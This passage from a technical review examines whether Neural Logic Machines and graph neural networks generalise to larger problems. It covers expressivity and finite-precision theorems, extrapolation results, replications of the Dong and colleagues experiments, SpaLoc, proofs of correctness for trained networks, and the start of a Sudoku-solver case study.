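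Luo and colleagues also prove that Neural Logic Machines are equivalent to higher-order graph neural networks, which keep a state for every group of nodes of a given size, such as every pair. A graph neural network that stores pairs can compute exactly the same functions as a Neural Logic Machine of breadth 3. In general, the breadth is one more than the size of the stored groups, because each update involves one extra object. For example, the update for the pair (x, z) combines information from (x, y) and (y, z) for every y. The logical form of the layers may make a network easier to design or interpret, but it doesn't let the network compute any function that a suitable graph neural network can't.

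Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Width Wall*, prove a similar hierarchy for hypergraph networks, whose inputs are groups of several members instead of pairs. They rank patterns by how many groups a network must track together to count each pattern. Each level contains functions that no network at a lower level can compute, regardless of how many units it has or how it is trained. Networks that first break every group into pairs do especially badly, because one committee of three people then looks the same as three committees of two. On Senate co-sponsorship records, a network that split groups into pairs classified 55% of the nodes correctly, while one that kept groups whole classified 93% correctly.

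The Width Wall limits what networks can represent on inputs of one fixed size, so it doesn't directly address what happens as inputs grow. It also assumes that a network combines information only within neighbourhoods and receives no identifiers or ordering. A Neural Logic Machine takes maxima over all objects, and in the blocks world it also receives an ordering (the SmallerID relation), so the theorem doesn't cover it, but Luo and colleagues' hierarchy does.

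### Layers needed for a long path

Breadth also affects how many layers a network needs. At breadth 2, information travels one edge per layer, so deciding whether a path of at most k edges joins two marked nodes requires a number of layers proportional to k. Luo and colleagues prove this by comparing two graphs, each made of two separate chains of k nodes. The marked nodes are the two ends of the same chain in one graph and ends of different chains in the other. Until information from the two marks meets, which takes about k/2 layers, every node in one graph has a counterpart in the other with identical surroundings, so the network gives the same output for both.

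At breadth 3, a network can double the distance it covers. With Near(d; x, y) meaning that a path of at most d edges joins x and y, the rule is

Near(2d; x, z) ← Near(d; x, z) ∨ ∃y (Near(d; x, y) ∧ Near(d; y, z))

Each doubling takes two layers, so paths of up to 64 edges need 12 layers, and the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of k. (Similar analyses exist for planning problems.)

The number of layers still grows with problem size, though. A classic result in logic is that no first-order formula can express "a path of some length joins x and y". A fixed-precision network with maxima, minima and a fixed number of layers therefore cannot compute connectivity at every size. Luo and colleagues get round this by repeating one layer, with the same weights each time, for between 2 log n and 3 log n rounds on a graph of n nodes. They show that one wider layer repeated D times can imitate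 any D different layers, so repetition does not in principle limit what the network can compute. Dong and colleagues' original design does not repeat layers.

### Fitting every small case

Luo and colleagues also prove a theorem about learning. It assumes fixed precision, which means that every number inside the network takes one of finitely many values, as on any real computer. Combining values over objects must also have only finitely many possible results, however many objects there are. A maximum and a mean rounded to a fixed number of decimals both meet this condition, but a sum doesn't, because it grows with the number of objects.

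The theorem applies when some network in a fixed-precision family computes the function f at every size. There is then a size N such that any network in the family that computes f correctly on every possible input with at most N objects also computes it correctly on every larger input.

The published proof is only a few lines long. With the last steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. A layer turns finitely many possible combinations of values into finitely many possible results, in the same way at every size. The family therefore contains only finitely many different functions, although the number of possible inputs is infinite.
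2. Every function g in the family that differs from f is wrong on at least one input. Let n(g) be the number of objects in the smallest input on which g is wrong.
3. Let N be the largest of these numbers. A largest one exists because there are only finitely many wrong functions.
4. A network that is right on every input up to size N cannot compute any of the wrong functions, since each of them fails somewhere at or below N. It must compute f.

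The argument is correct, but it supports the practical claim much less than it might seem to. The proof gives no value for N. Luo and colleagues bound the number of mappings from one internal value to another, which with eight bits per value is 256^256, or about 3 × 10^616. This doesn't bound N, because even a small family could contain a function that agrees with f up to an enormous size and then differs. Making the network wider or deeper doesn't help, because it adds functions to the family, some of which may be right on small inputs and wrong on large ones, so N can only rise or stay the same.

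Training must also cover every input up to size N. With a single undirected relation, there are 2^45, or about 35 trillion, graphs on 10 named nodes. If graphs that differ only in their node names count as one, there are about 12 million. Counted the same way, there are more than 10^38 graphs on 20 nodes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this is a far stronger requirement than ordinary training on samples. Their experiments used 800 training graphs of a given size.

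What I think matters most for a claim about logical predicates is that the proof makes no use of them. 

The theorem requires only a finite family of functions that accept inputs of every size. It also holds for a fixed-precision Transformer that reads raw symbols, with strings in place of graphs. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) states the general result for strings that the length needed to distinguish every pair of functions in a class is finite if and only if the class is finite.

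Chen and colleagues then ask when that length can be calculated in advance. For finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and switch between c states, the length is at most 2c − 2. An automaton with ten states may therefore require every string of up to 18 symbols, which is about half a million strings if there are two symbols. For context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as matching brackets, no algorithm can compute a sufficient length. In general, a computable bound exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same function. One direction follows because an algorithm that had the bound could compare the two functions on every input up to that length.

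*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) studies C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting symbols, which is closely linked to what Transformers can compute. For fixed-precision Transformers, training strings whose length is exponential in the size of the program are sufficient, and in the worst case at least one string of exponential length is necessary. For C-RASP as a whole, no computable bound on the required length exists, even with two layers. The proof turns equations in whole numbers into programs that accept a string only if its symbol counts solve the equation. Such a program can reject every string short enough to test and still accept a much longer one. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) obtains computable bounds for networks with many layers by restricting them to fixed precision.

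For Neural Logic Machines of breadth 3 or more, the same reasoning rules out any general formula for N. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary first-order sentence is true in some finite structure. The problem remains undecidable for sentences with only three variables, and a network of breadth 3 can compute any such sentence. If N could be calculated from the network's dimensions, running the network on every input up to that size would show whether the sentence is true in some finite structure, which no algorithm can do for every such sentence. N still exists for each family, but no general method can find a number that is certain to be large enough.

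### Training data that fits two rules

When the training problems stop short of N, a network can fit all of them with a rule that fails on larger problems. Suppose a network has to learn whether two nodes are connected, and its training graphs have at most five nodes. A shortest path never visits a node twice, so in these graphs it has at most four edges. The rules "x and y are connected" and "x and y are connected within four steps" therefore give the same answer for every pair of nodes in every training graph. A network could follow either rule and be right about all 1,099 graphs on one to five named nodes. The smallest graph on which the rules differ is a chain of six nodes, whose ends are five steps apart.

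Both rules are lifted, so the architecture doesn't favour the right one. A network of breadth 3 with four layers can compute "within four steps" by doubling twice, but it cannot compute connectivity at every size. It can reach zero training error, but it will then be wrong on some larger graph. Luo and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to this network, because the right function is not in the family. With a repeated layer, a family can contain both rules, and which one the network learns depends on the starting weights and the training method.

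Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, work out what the training method does in a case simple enough to solve exactly. A graph neural network with one layer has to count the edges in a graph. For a graph with n nodes and m edges, its output is

c · n + 2w · m

where c and w depend on the weights. The solution that works for every graph is c = 0 and w = 1/2. Now suppose that every training graph is a ring, so that m = n. Any weights with c + 2w = 1 then fit perfectly, including c = 1 and w = 0, which simply counts the nodes. On a graph of 10 nodes with all 45 possible edges, this solution answers 10.

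In this example, adding rings of other sizes to the training set doesn't help, because the node-counting solution is right for all of them. Gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting weights to reduce the error, ends at the solution that fits the training data and is closest to its random starting point. The probability that this is the general solution is zero. But if the training set contains graphs with different ratios of edges to nodes, only the general solution fits.

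Yehudai and colleagues extend the point to deeper networks through the local patterns that a network can detect around a node. With one layer and no node features, the pattern is the node's number of neighbours. With two layers, it also includes how many neighbours each of those neighbours has. Suppose that every large graph contains a node whose pattern never occurs in the small ones. Then for any numerical task that a graph neural network can solve, there is another network, with at most three more layers, that is perfect on the small graphs and has arbitrarily large error on all the large ones. It changes its answer when it detects an unfamiliar pattern.

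This proves only that bad solutions exist, so Yehudai and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether training finds them. They labelled random graphs with the output of a fixed "teacher" network and trained a "student" network of the same design to reproduce those labels, which guarantees that a solution for all sizes exists. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, and each possible edge was present with probability 0.3. The student's error on new graphs of that size was practically zero, but it rose steadily as the test graphs grew to 150 nodes. The student did much better when the edge probability fell as the graphs grew, so that nodes kept the same average number of neighbours. On test graphs of 100 nodes, its error was lowest at an edge probability of 0.15, which gives nodes about as many neighbours as in training.

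### Maxima, sums and values outside the training range

The networks in those experiments add up the values of a node's neighbours, so the result grows with the number of neighbours, whereas a maximum stays in the same range. Luo and colleagues compared sum and maximum in Neural Logic Machines of breadth 3 that received the same input relations. Both versions reached 100% accuracy at the training size on every task in the table below. The table shows their accuracy on larger problems, averaged over three training runs.

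| Task | Objects in training | Objects in test | With maximum | With sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | 20 | 80 | 100% | 35.7% |
| Uncle | 20 | 80 | 100% | 50.8% |
| Connected within four steps | 10 | 80 | 100% | 77.8% |
| Triangle in the graph | 10 | 30 | 100% | 80.6% |

Relational input and shared weights were therefore not enough for generalisation to larger problems. The operation that combines values over objects made the difference.

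Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, offer an explanation for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Outside the range of the training data, such a network's output soon follows a straight line in any direction away from the origin. For example, if a network learns x² from values between −1 and 1 and then continues at the curve's slope at 1, it gives 19 instead of 100 at x = 10. They prove the straight-line behaviour for two-layer networks in an idealised setting, with infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps, and observe it in ordinary networks of various depths and widths.

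The network can extrapolate correctly if the function it has to learn is linear and the training data covers every direction. Xu and colleagues infer that a graph neural network will extrapolate well if its architecture or input already contains the non-linear parts of the task. In the shortest-path problem, for example, the distance to a node is the minimum, over its neighbours, of the neighbour's distance plus the length of the connecting edge. A network that takes the minimum by design has to learn only the addition, but one that sums over neighbours must also learn to approximate the minimum, and that approximation may fail for larger numbers. Xu and colleagues prove their hypothesis in a simplified case and support it with experiments on finding shortest paths, finding the largest number of neighbours any node in a graph has, and predicting the motion of bodies under gravity.

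This gives a better argument for the Neural Logic Machine than the finiteness theorem does. All its values lie between 0 and 1, and taking maxima and minima keeps them there, so adding objects never gives its learned parts inputs outside that range. But a larger problem can still produce combinations of values that never occurred in training, or need more inference steps than the network has layers. The minimum also has to suit the task, and a designer who builds it in supplies part of the solution.

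### Guarantees for other sizes, 2025–2026

The central question in Levin, Ma and colleagues' *On Transferring Transferability* (2025) is whether an operation suits a task. They first ask when a small input and a large one count as equivalent. One option is to repeat every element equally often, which preserves the mean and maximum of a set but doubles the sum if every element appears twice. Another is to add zeros, which preserves the sum but changes the mean. By their definition, a network transfers across sizes if it treats equivalent inputs alike and its output changes only gradually between nearby inputs.

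No operation is best for every task. In one experiment, the target depended on the overall distribution of a set of points, and a network that took means generalised best to larger sets. In another, the target was the largest distance of any point from the origin, and a network that took maxima did best. The accompanying theorem bounds the gap between the average error in training and the expected error on infinitely large inputs. The gap shrinks to zero as the number and size of the training examples both increase, but adding more examples of the same size doesn't remove it.

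Many logical relations don't change gradually, which puts them outside this theory. For example, suppose a single edge joins two groups of 500 nodes. Removing it changes only two of the million entries in the adjacency matrix, so the graph hardly changes by the distances Levin and colleagues use. Yet about half of all pairs of nodes are no longer connected. Levin and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover every way inputs can grow.

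Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, come closer to the guarantee that one would want. They give conditions under which a graph neural network that fits a finite set of small graphs must be approximately right on graphs of every size, in the worst case and not just on average. Where Luo and colleagues rely on a finite number of functions, Wittig and colleagues rely on a finite list of training inputs such that every possible input, of any size, lies within some distance r of one on the list. For an input x and its nearest training example x′,

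error at x ≤ (change in the network from x to x′) + (error at x′) + (change in the target from x′ to x)

Training makes the middle term small. An added penalty keeps the network from changing too steeply, and the target must not change too steeply either. For example, if neither changes by more than twice the distance between two inputs, r is 0.01 and the error at x′ is 0.01, then the error at x is at most 0.05. The framework covers shortest paths, the cost of minimum spanning trees (the cheapest way to connect all nodes) and some other optimisation problems. Wittig and colleagues also prove that standard graph neural networks cannot learn some other tasks.

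Meeting these conditions requires knowing the task well enough to choose training graphs that come close to every possible input, and knowing how steeply the right answer can change. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) instead trains the network on the individual steps of an algorithm, written as binary instructions. This gives exact results in an idealised setting with infinitely wide networks, but the fixed number of features per node limits how large a graph the network can process correctly. The method also requires knowing the algorithm beforehand.

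### From a family to one trained network

Theorems about what a family of networks cannot represent apply to every trained network in it, so they can show that a test score is misleading. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, a Neural Logic Machine of breadth 2 that used sums detected triangles with 82% accuracy on 10-node graphs and 48% on 30-node graphs. No network of breadth 2 can detect triangles in general, so this one must have relied on some other feature that often accompanied them.

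Theorems about what a family of networks can represent don't establish what training will find. Breadth 4 is enough to detect groups of four nodes all linked to one another, but networks of breadth 4 reached only 82% with maxima and 84% with sums, even at the training size. Luo and colleagues don't know why. Equivalent families can also differ in how easily they learn. On connectivity at any distance, a Neural Logic Machine of breadth 3 with maxima reached 100% at the training size, while the equivalent graph neural network reached 84%.

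A proof that a particular trained network is correct has to depend on its actual weights. Checking every input up to a given size would prove the network correct only for those sizes. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every network of breadth 3, whether it is correct at all sizes. Individual networks may still be easy to verify, such as the one from which Zimmer and colleagues extracted a three-line grandparent program. If nobody can reduce a trained network to such a program, the main evidence for its correctness has to come from tests on larger problems.

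## The Neural Logic Machine experiments and their replication

Dong and colleagues trained Neural Logic Machines on small instances of thirteen tasks and tested them on instances about four or five times as large. The networks scored 100% on every task at both sizes. These results are the main experimental support for the claim that such networks learn general rules.

Ten of the tasks are supervised, meaning that training provides the right answer for every person, node or pair. In the five family tasks, the input lists who is whose father, mother, son and daughter. The network must identify who has a father, who has a sister, and which pairs are related as grandparent, uncle or maternal great-uncle (an uncle of one's mother). In the five graph tasks, the input gives the edges and each node's colour. The network must identify nodes next to a red node, nodes with exactly one or exactly two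 outgoing edges, and pairs joined by a path of at most four or at most six edges.

In the other three tasks, the network chooses moves and learns by trial and error. It sorts a list by swapping two entries at a time, walks through a graph from a start node to a target node, or moves blocks until they match a target arrangement. It receives a reward of 1 for finishing and loses 0.01 for each move.

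The table below lists the sizes, the baseline memory network's scores, and how many of ten Neural Logic Machine runs "graduated", a criterion explained later. For the supervised tasks, the memory network's score is its accuracy averaged over the true and false classes. For the last three tasks, it is the share of instances solved, and the smaller test has 10 objects.

| Task | Objects in training | Objects in larger test | Memory network, small test | Memory network, larger test | Neural Logic Machine runs that graduated |
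|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a father | 20 | 100 | 99.9% | 65.2% | 10 |
| Has a sister | 20 | 100 | 85.5% | 66.4% | 10 |
| Grandparent | 20 | 100 | 84.7% | 63.7% | 10 |
| Uncle | 20 | 100 | 85.8% | 64.0% | 9 |
| Maternal great-uncle | 20 | 100 | 98.4% | 81.7% | 2 |
| Next to a red node | 10 | 50 | 94.6% | 91.9% | 9 |
| Path of at most 4 edges | 10 | 50 | 90.5% | 88.0% | 10 |
| Path of at most 6 edges | 10 | 50 | 58.8% | 67.9% | 6 |
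| Exactly one outgoing edge | 10 | 50 | 99.7% | 81.2% | 10 |
| Exactly two outgoing edges | 10 | 50 | 61.8% | 87.7% | 10 |
| Sorting | 4 to 10 | 50 | 100% | 90% | 10 |
| Path-finding | 3 to 12 | 50 | 45% | 12% | 6 |
| Blocks world | 2 to 12 | 50 | 0% | 0% | 4 |

Each score comes from 1,000 random instances. A family of 100 people has 9,900 ordered pairs, so a score of 100% on the grandparent task means nearly ten million correct decisions.

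Like the Neural Logic Machine, ∂ILP, the system that gives weights to written rules, scored 100% at both sizes on nine of the ten supervised tasks. It ran out of memory on the tenth, "exactly two outgoing edges", and Dong and colleagues give no results for it on the three decision tasks because it could not scale up to them. On the simpler tasks, the Neural Logic Machine's advantage over ∂ILP was that it needed no rule templates. Its better size generalisation shows only on tasks where ∂ILP could not run. Evans and Grefenstette also report reasonable performance from ∂ILP with up to 20% of the training examples mislabelled.

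### A baseline with the same facts

The memory network received the same predicates as the Neural Logic Machine. Each memory slot contains the identification numbers of two people, followed by a list of zeros and ones that records which relations hold between them. To decide whether someone has a father, the network takes that person's number as a question, queries the memory four times and answers.

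The model's sharp drop on the father task was not unusual. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, fell by 16 to 35 percentage points on six of the ten supervised tasks. Supplying logical relations is therefore not enough to make a network generalise to unseen problem sizes.

The results on the other four tasks are less clear. Two scores hardly changed. Two rose on larger graphs, but these were so low at the training size that they could hardly have fallen. The memory network solved no blocks world problems at all. Low scores on larger problems are evidence about the effect of size only if the network had mastered the small ones.

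The comparison also doesn't identify which part of the Neural Logic Machine accounts for the difference in results, because the two networks differ in many ways. The memory network refers to people by arbitrary numbers, so its answers can depend on how people are numbered. It has no built-in maximum or minimum over people. It also has to find the relevant slot among 9,900 pairs instead of 380 with the same four queries, which probably contributes to its poor performance. Luo and colleagues' later comparison of maxima with sums is more informative here, because it changed only one component.

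### Curriculum and graduation

For the decision tasks, Dong and colleagues used a curriculum of gradually larger training instances. Blocks world has eleven lessons, from 2 blocks to 12. The training program periodically gives the network an exam on new instances drawn from three recent lessons, and moves it to the next lesson if its success rate reaches a threshold. The threshold rises by half a percentage point per lesson, from 95% to 100%. The program also sorts the exam instances into those the network solved and those it failed. In blocks world, it draws 60% of the training instances from the solved pool and 40% from the failed pool, so that the network keeps training on problems it gets wrong.

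A run graduates if it passes the last exam without a failure. In blocks world this exam has 3,000 episodes, so a network that failed on one instance in 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of passing on each attempt. For the supervised tasks, a run graduates if its training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, falls below a threshold that is usually 10⁻⁶.

Across all thirteen tasks, 106 of the 130 runs graduated, and most of the failures were in the harder tasks. The graduation rate was 20% on the maternal great-uncle task, 40% on blocks world, and 60% each on path-finding and on paths of at most six edges. Dong and colleagues attribute the great-uncle result to the small number of great-uncles in random families of 20. When they allowed training families of up to 30 people, half of the runs graduated.

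The scores of 100% evidently describe only graduated runs, since an average that included eight failed great-uncle runs would be lower. Graduation depends only on small instances, so anyone can discard the failed runs without testing on large ones, which makes this selection legitimate in one important respect. But it means the experiments support only the claim that a Neural Logic Machine will solve large problems if it has mastered the small ones, not merely been trained on them.

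The narrower claim is still interesting because it can easily be false, as the counting rule for founders shows. Thirteen perfect scores also make it look more thoroughly tested than it is. Dong and colleagues do not report how many graduated runs they tested on the larger instances. If they tested one per task, the evidence comes from thirteen networks. For the great-uncle task, it comes from at most two of the original ten runs.

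A low graduation rate also means that more training runs are needed to get a successful model. At a rate of 20%, it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success, and at 40% it takes six. Ten runs also estimate the rates only roughly. Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, calculate 95% confidence intervals of 2.5% to 55.6% for the great-uncle task and 26.2% to 87.8% for paths of at most six edges.

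### 100,000 blocks worlds without a failure

The network had no failures in 100,000 random blocks worlds, and Dong and colleagues calculate from this, with 99.7% confidence, that its accuracy is at least 99.98%. The statistics are sound and slightly conservative, since an exact calculation gives a lower bound of 99.99%.

The figure applies to one network and to worlds drawn from one generator, and the number of blocks in these worlds is not reported. The generator adds blocks one at a time, placing each on a spot chosen at random from the ground and the tops of the existing towers. While there is only one tower, the next block lands on it with probability 1/2. The chance that a 50-block world is a single tower is therefore 1 in 2^49, or about 1 in 560 trillion, so a network could fail on every such tower and still pass this check.

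By a rough calculation, a typical world from this generator has about four towers when it has 12 blocks and about nine when it has 50. The average tower grows only from about three blocks to between five and six, although the number of blocks quadruples.

### What stayed fixed while size grew

In all ten supervised tasks, the number of reasoning steps needed does not grow with the size of the instance. The connectivity tasks, for example, test only for paths of at most four or six edges, however large the graph. Without such a limit, no Neural Logic Machine with a fixed number of layers could solve these tasks on every graph.

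Path-finding was similarly limited, with a distance from start to target of at most 5 in training and exactly 4 in the tests. The network chooses one step at a time, so after a correct first move the remaining distance is 3. A graph with 50 nodes offers more wrong turns than one with 10, but the route is not longer. Dong and colleagues chose these distances to restrict the number of deduction steps, following an earlier experiment with the Differentiable Neural Computer, a network with an external memory. That network found the shortest path 55.3% of the time in a similar setting.

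Sorting is easier than it looks, because the network receives every comparison between two positions and between two values. One rule is enough:

Swap(x, y) ← Before(x, y) ∧ Greater(x, y)

The rule is to swap two entries if the earlier one is greater. Each such swap reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order, so the list must end up sorted even if the network picks among these pairs at random. Dong and colleagues call this a trivial solution. Marra and colleagues list sorting among the network's encouraging results, but the success rate alone is weak evidence, because the rule has no quantifier and takes a single step, and the memory network also sorted 90% of the lists with 50 entries.

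The number of swaps is much better evidence. For 50 entries, the memory network needed 987 swaps on average, while the Neural Logic Machine needed 45. The smallest possible number for a random list of 50 averages 45.5 (the length of the list minus the average number of cycles in a random permutation), so the Neural Logic Machine used about as few swaps as possible. One way to do this is selection sort, which puts the smallest entry first, then the next smallest second, and so on. Finding the smallest remaining entry requires a quantifier, because it means checking that no other remaining entry is smaller. Dong and colleagues observed that some of their networks behaved like selection sort and others like bubble sort, which swaps neighbours and would need about 612 swaps. The network behind the reported average had evidently learned something like selection sort, and it worked just as well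 on lists five times as long as any in training.

Blocks world is the hardest of the thirteen tasks, and its number of moves does grow, from an average of 12 with 10 blocks to 84 with 50. (Taking every block down to the ground and then building the target takes at most 100 moves with 50 blocks.) But each decision remains shallow. In the rules that Dong and colleagues wrote by hand, a block should move only if it is clear and some block below it is out of place. The network's input compares the coordinates of every two objects, so "same column and lower" identifies every block below in one step, at any height. If the input showed only which block rests directly on which, finding the blocks below could take many steps in a tall tower.

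The network had other help on this task. Its input joined the representation of each block in the current world to that of the same block in the target world, and it was also trained to predict whether a move is valid and what effect it has. These choices don't undermine the result at 50 blocks, but they mean the network did not learn the whole solution from rewards.

Of the six tests set out earlier, these experiments cover more objects well but barely cover greater inference depth. Even with more objects, a wrong rule can score perfectly. The readable program that checks for a mother instead of a father scored 100% on families from this same generator, so the Neural Logic Machine's perfect score on the father task does not rule out the same mistake.

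### Differentiable Logic Machines on the same tasks

Zimmer and colleagues repeated the ten supervised tasks with their Differentiable Logic Machine, which turns into explicit rules at the end of training. The best of ten runs scored 100% on every task at both sizes, averaged over 250 random instances. On the great-uncle task, 70% of the runs reached 100% on the training instances, compared with 20% for the Neural Logic Machine. On the task involving paths of at most six edges, 90% and 60% did, respectively. All runs succeeded on the other tasks except "next to a red node", where 90% did.

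This suggests that forcing a network to choose among logical operations need not make training less reliable, and may make it more reliable. The comparison is loose, though, because the Differentiable Logic Machine had nine layers on the great-uncle task and the Neural Logic Machine had four. Also, with ten runs each, a gap as wide as 90% against 60% would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the true rates were equal. Zimmer and colleagues took the accuracies of the Neural Logic Machine and ∂ILP on these tasks from the 2019 paper, so their table does not independently confirm them.

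They did run another rule learner, dNL-ILP, after searching for good settings themselves. It learns explicit lifted rules, but its accuracy on the "exactly two outgoing edges" task fell from 83.4% with 10 nodes to 8.2% with 50. None of its ten runs had fitted the training instances perfectly. This is consistent with the narrower claim above, which requires mastering the small problems first.

Zimmer and colleagues evaluated the Neural Logic Machine alongside their own system, the Differentiable Logic Machine, on the decision tasks. The table shows the percentage of instances solved by the best run of each. The third column gives results for the Differentiable Logic Machine when it keeps its soft weights, and the last column gives its results when it has to produce explicit rules.

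| Task and size | Neural Logic Machine | Differentiable Logic Machine, soft weights | Differentiable Logic Machine, explicit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, 10 entries | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sorting, 50 entries | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Path-finding, 10 nodes | 100 | 100 | 72.8 |
| Path-finding, 50 nodes | 100 | 100 | 24.4 |
| Blocks world, 10 blocks | 100 | 100 | no working policy |
| Blocks world, 50 blocks | 100 | 100 | no working policy |

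The second column is the closest thing to an outside replication of the 2019 decision results, and it agrees with them. It also has the same main limitation, because it shows the best run and gives no success rate across runs. NLRL, a rule learner descended from ∂ILP, sorted 97% of lists with 10 entries and ran out of memory on lists with 50.

Zimmer and colleagues built the explicit path-finding policy by training several networks in sequence, each of which could use the predicates that the earlier ones had invented. The policy is lifted and readable, but its success rate still fell by two thirds between 10 and 50 nodes. Longer routes probably don't explain the drop, because the networks that solved every instance earned the same average reward, 0.970, at both sizes. Like dNL-ILP, this policy failed on some of the small instances.

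After training with 7 blocks, the explicit blocks-world policy that the system learned by imitating a teacher solved every instance at both sizes. Its average reward with 50 blocks was 0.230, compared with 0.153 for the Neural Logic Machine. If each move reduces the reward by 0.01, as in the original experiments, the policy finished about eight moves sooner on average.

### Images as input, and families of 2,000

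Dong and colleagues tried replacing supplied properties with raw data in one experiment. They gave each node of a graph an image of a handwritten MNIST digit instead of a colour, and the task was to identify the nodes next to a zero. A small image-recognition network turned each image into ten numbers, which the Neural Logic Machine used as properties, and the two were trained together. After 100,000 training examples with 10 nodes each, the system was 99.4% accurate on graphs with 50 nodes.

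So a network can still generalise to unseen problem sizes when part of its input is raw. But the network was given the edges as a relation, and recognising digits is an easy perceptual problem. The harder case, in which a network has to discover the relations itself, remained untested.

Another obstacle is memory, which at breadth 3 grows with the cube of the number of people. *Sparse and Local Networks for Hypergraph Reasoning* (Xiao, Kaelbling and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by introducing SpaLoc, a version of the Neural Logic Machine that exploits how rare most relations are. Very few triples in a large family consist of a grandparent, a parent and a child. SpaLoc therefore stores a list of the entries that matter and treats all others as zero. For each entry, the network learns an importance score between 0 and 1. A penalty during training pushes most scores towards zero, and the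 trained network drops every entry that scores below 0.05. On the uncle task with 200 people, this reduced memory use from 3,846 to 214 megabytes.

To train on very large families, SpaLoc uses samples of about 20 people. A sample can leave out the person who links a grandparent to a grandchild, in which case the correct label no longer follows from the visible facts. Xiao and colleagues therefore multiply each label by the fraction of short paths between the two people in the full family that remain in the sample. They also choose each sample by starting from a few people and adding their relatives. When they picked 20 people at random from a family of 2,000, the score on the grandparent task was 0%, compared with 100% for samples of relatives.

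When SpaLoc was trained on families of 20 and tested on families of 100, it scored 100% on all seven family tasks tried, with three runs per task. After training on families of 2,000, it scored 100% on six of the tasks and 98% on the sister task. The test families in the second case were smaller than the training families, so the result is evidence that training scales, but little evidence about generalisation to larger problems.

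The same experiments include a repeat of the memory-network comparison. The memory network's class-averaged accuracy was about 65% on four tasks and 81% on the great-uncle task, close to the 2019 figures. The experiments also include a graph neural network limited to relations between pairs. Trained on families of 20, it scored 99.95% on grandparents but only 54.7% on maternal great-uncles, where a constant guess would score 50%. The original Neural Logic Machine again scored 100%. These findings support the 2019 results, but they are not quite independent because Jiayuan Mao is an author of both papers.

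SpaLoc also did well on large collections of real facts. It had the best score on all twelve datasets in which the test graphs contain different entities from the training graphs. In those tests, it had to separate true facts from false ones. SpaLoc and similar methods score close to zero when they instead have to rank the right answer above every other entity in the collection. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the methods storing no information about particular entities. They also warn that focusing on close relatives, which lets the network handle more people, may fail where the answer depends on a long chain, such as whether two people are fifth cousins.

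### The ten tasks again, with proofs

Recent work uses the architecture as a component as well as a benchmark. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning*, for example, builds its shared store of learned predicates from Neural Logic Machine layers of different depths. Hara and Watanabe's November 2026 study is the most informative one to revisit the original tasks. They trained a different relational network on new versions of the ten supervised tasks and tried to prove each trained network correct for every number of objects, instead of relying on test scores.

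In the first stage of the proof, a program computes bounds on every value inside the network that hold for any number of objects. In one network for the father task, the final value lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one. The network outputs "yes" when this value is zero or more, so it must compute "there exists a y who is the father of x". In the second stage, the program checks whether the extracted formula is equivalent to the intended rule. No procedure can do this for every formula, so the checker covers a restricted class and reports anything outside it as inconclusive.

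Of 100 runs on the ten tasks, 74 ended with a proof. The hard tasks again had low success rates, with proofs in 4 of 10 runs for uncle and 2 of 10 each for maternal great-uncle and paths of at most six edges. The Neural Logic Machine graduated more often on uncle and on six-edge paths, but graduation is a weaker condition than a proof, and the training data differed. Hara and Watanabe also gave their networks more help, such as a proven "brother" relation as input to the network for uncle. The checker needs the intended rule in advance, so the method cannot certify a network for a task whose rule nobody knows.

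These proofs can show how well test scores indicate correctness. Hara and Watanabe trained on instances with 10 to 40 objects and tested on instances with up to 500. Including four additional tasks, 108 runs made no errors on any validation or test instance, and 96 of those had a proof of correctness. Making no errors on larger instances was therefore a good sign that the network had learned the right rule, at least for tasks like these.

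It was not a guarantee, and larger tests were not always harder to pass. On paths of at most six edges, eight of the ten final networks were provably wrong. Their flaws showed on small graphs, where average accuracy over the ten runs was 81.3% with 10 nodes. With 500 nodes it was 100%. In these random graphs, a path of at most six edges joined every pair of nodes once there were 500 of them, so a network that always answered "yes" would also have been perfect. (This cannot explain the Neural Logic Machine's scores in 2019. The memory network's class-averaged results show that both answers occurred in those tests.)

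Two other networks, which were meant to find nodes with exactly one and exactly two outgoing edges, made no errors at any size. But their formulas also included an unnecessary condition that at least one node in the graph is not red. Each node was red with probability 1/4, so a graph of 10 nodes is entirely red about once in a million. This is even rarer for larger graphs, so testing on them made the mistake harder to find. The Neural Logic Machines of 2019 could have learned the same unnecessary condition, because they also received the nodes' colours while learning to count edges.

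## The Sudoku solver fed row, column and submatrix predicates

In *Neuro-Symbolic Sudoku Solver*, Hathidara and Pandey (2023) trained a Neural Logic Machine to fill the last few empty cells of a 9×9 Sudoku, a task that was not among the thirteen on which Dong and colleagues tested the architecture. They report that it solved every test board when it had enough moves, and take this as support for the claim that such networks solve problems systematically. However, the boards had at most ten empty cells, and one short rule is nearly enough to solve such boards.

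### Three predicates in place of the grid

In a solved Sudoku, each row, each column and each 3×3 box contains the digits 1 to 9 once. Hathidara and Pandey never show the network the grid itself. A program reads the grid and computes three predicates:

- isRow(r, x): digit x already appears somewhere in row r.
- isColumn(c, x): digit x already appears somewhere in column c.
- isSubMat(r, c, x): digit x already appears in the 3×3 box (the "submatrix") that contains the cell in row r and column c.

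The first two give 9×9 tables of truth values, and the third gives a 9×9×9 block. The network has breadth 3, and its inputs for properties and for predicates without arguments are empty. Its objects are the numbers 1 to 9, each serving as a row, a column and a digit. A softmax output picks a cell and a digit to write in it.

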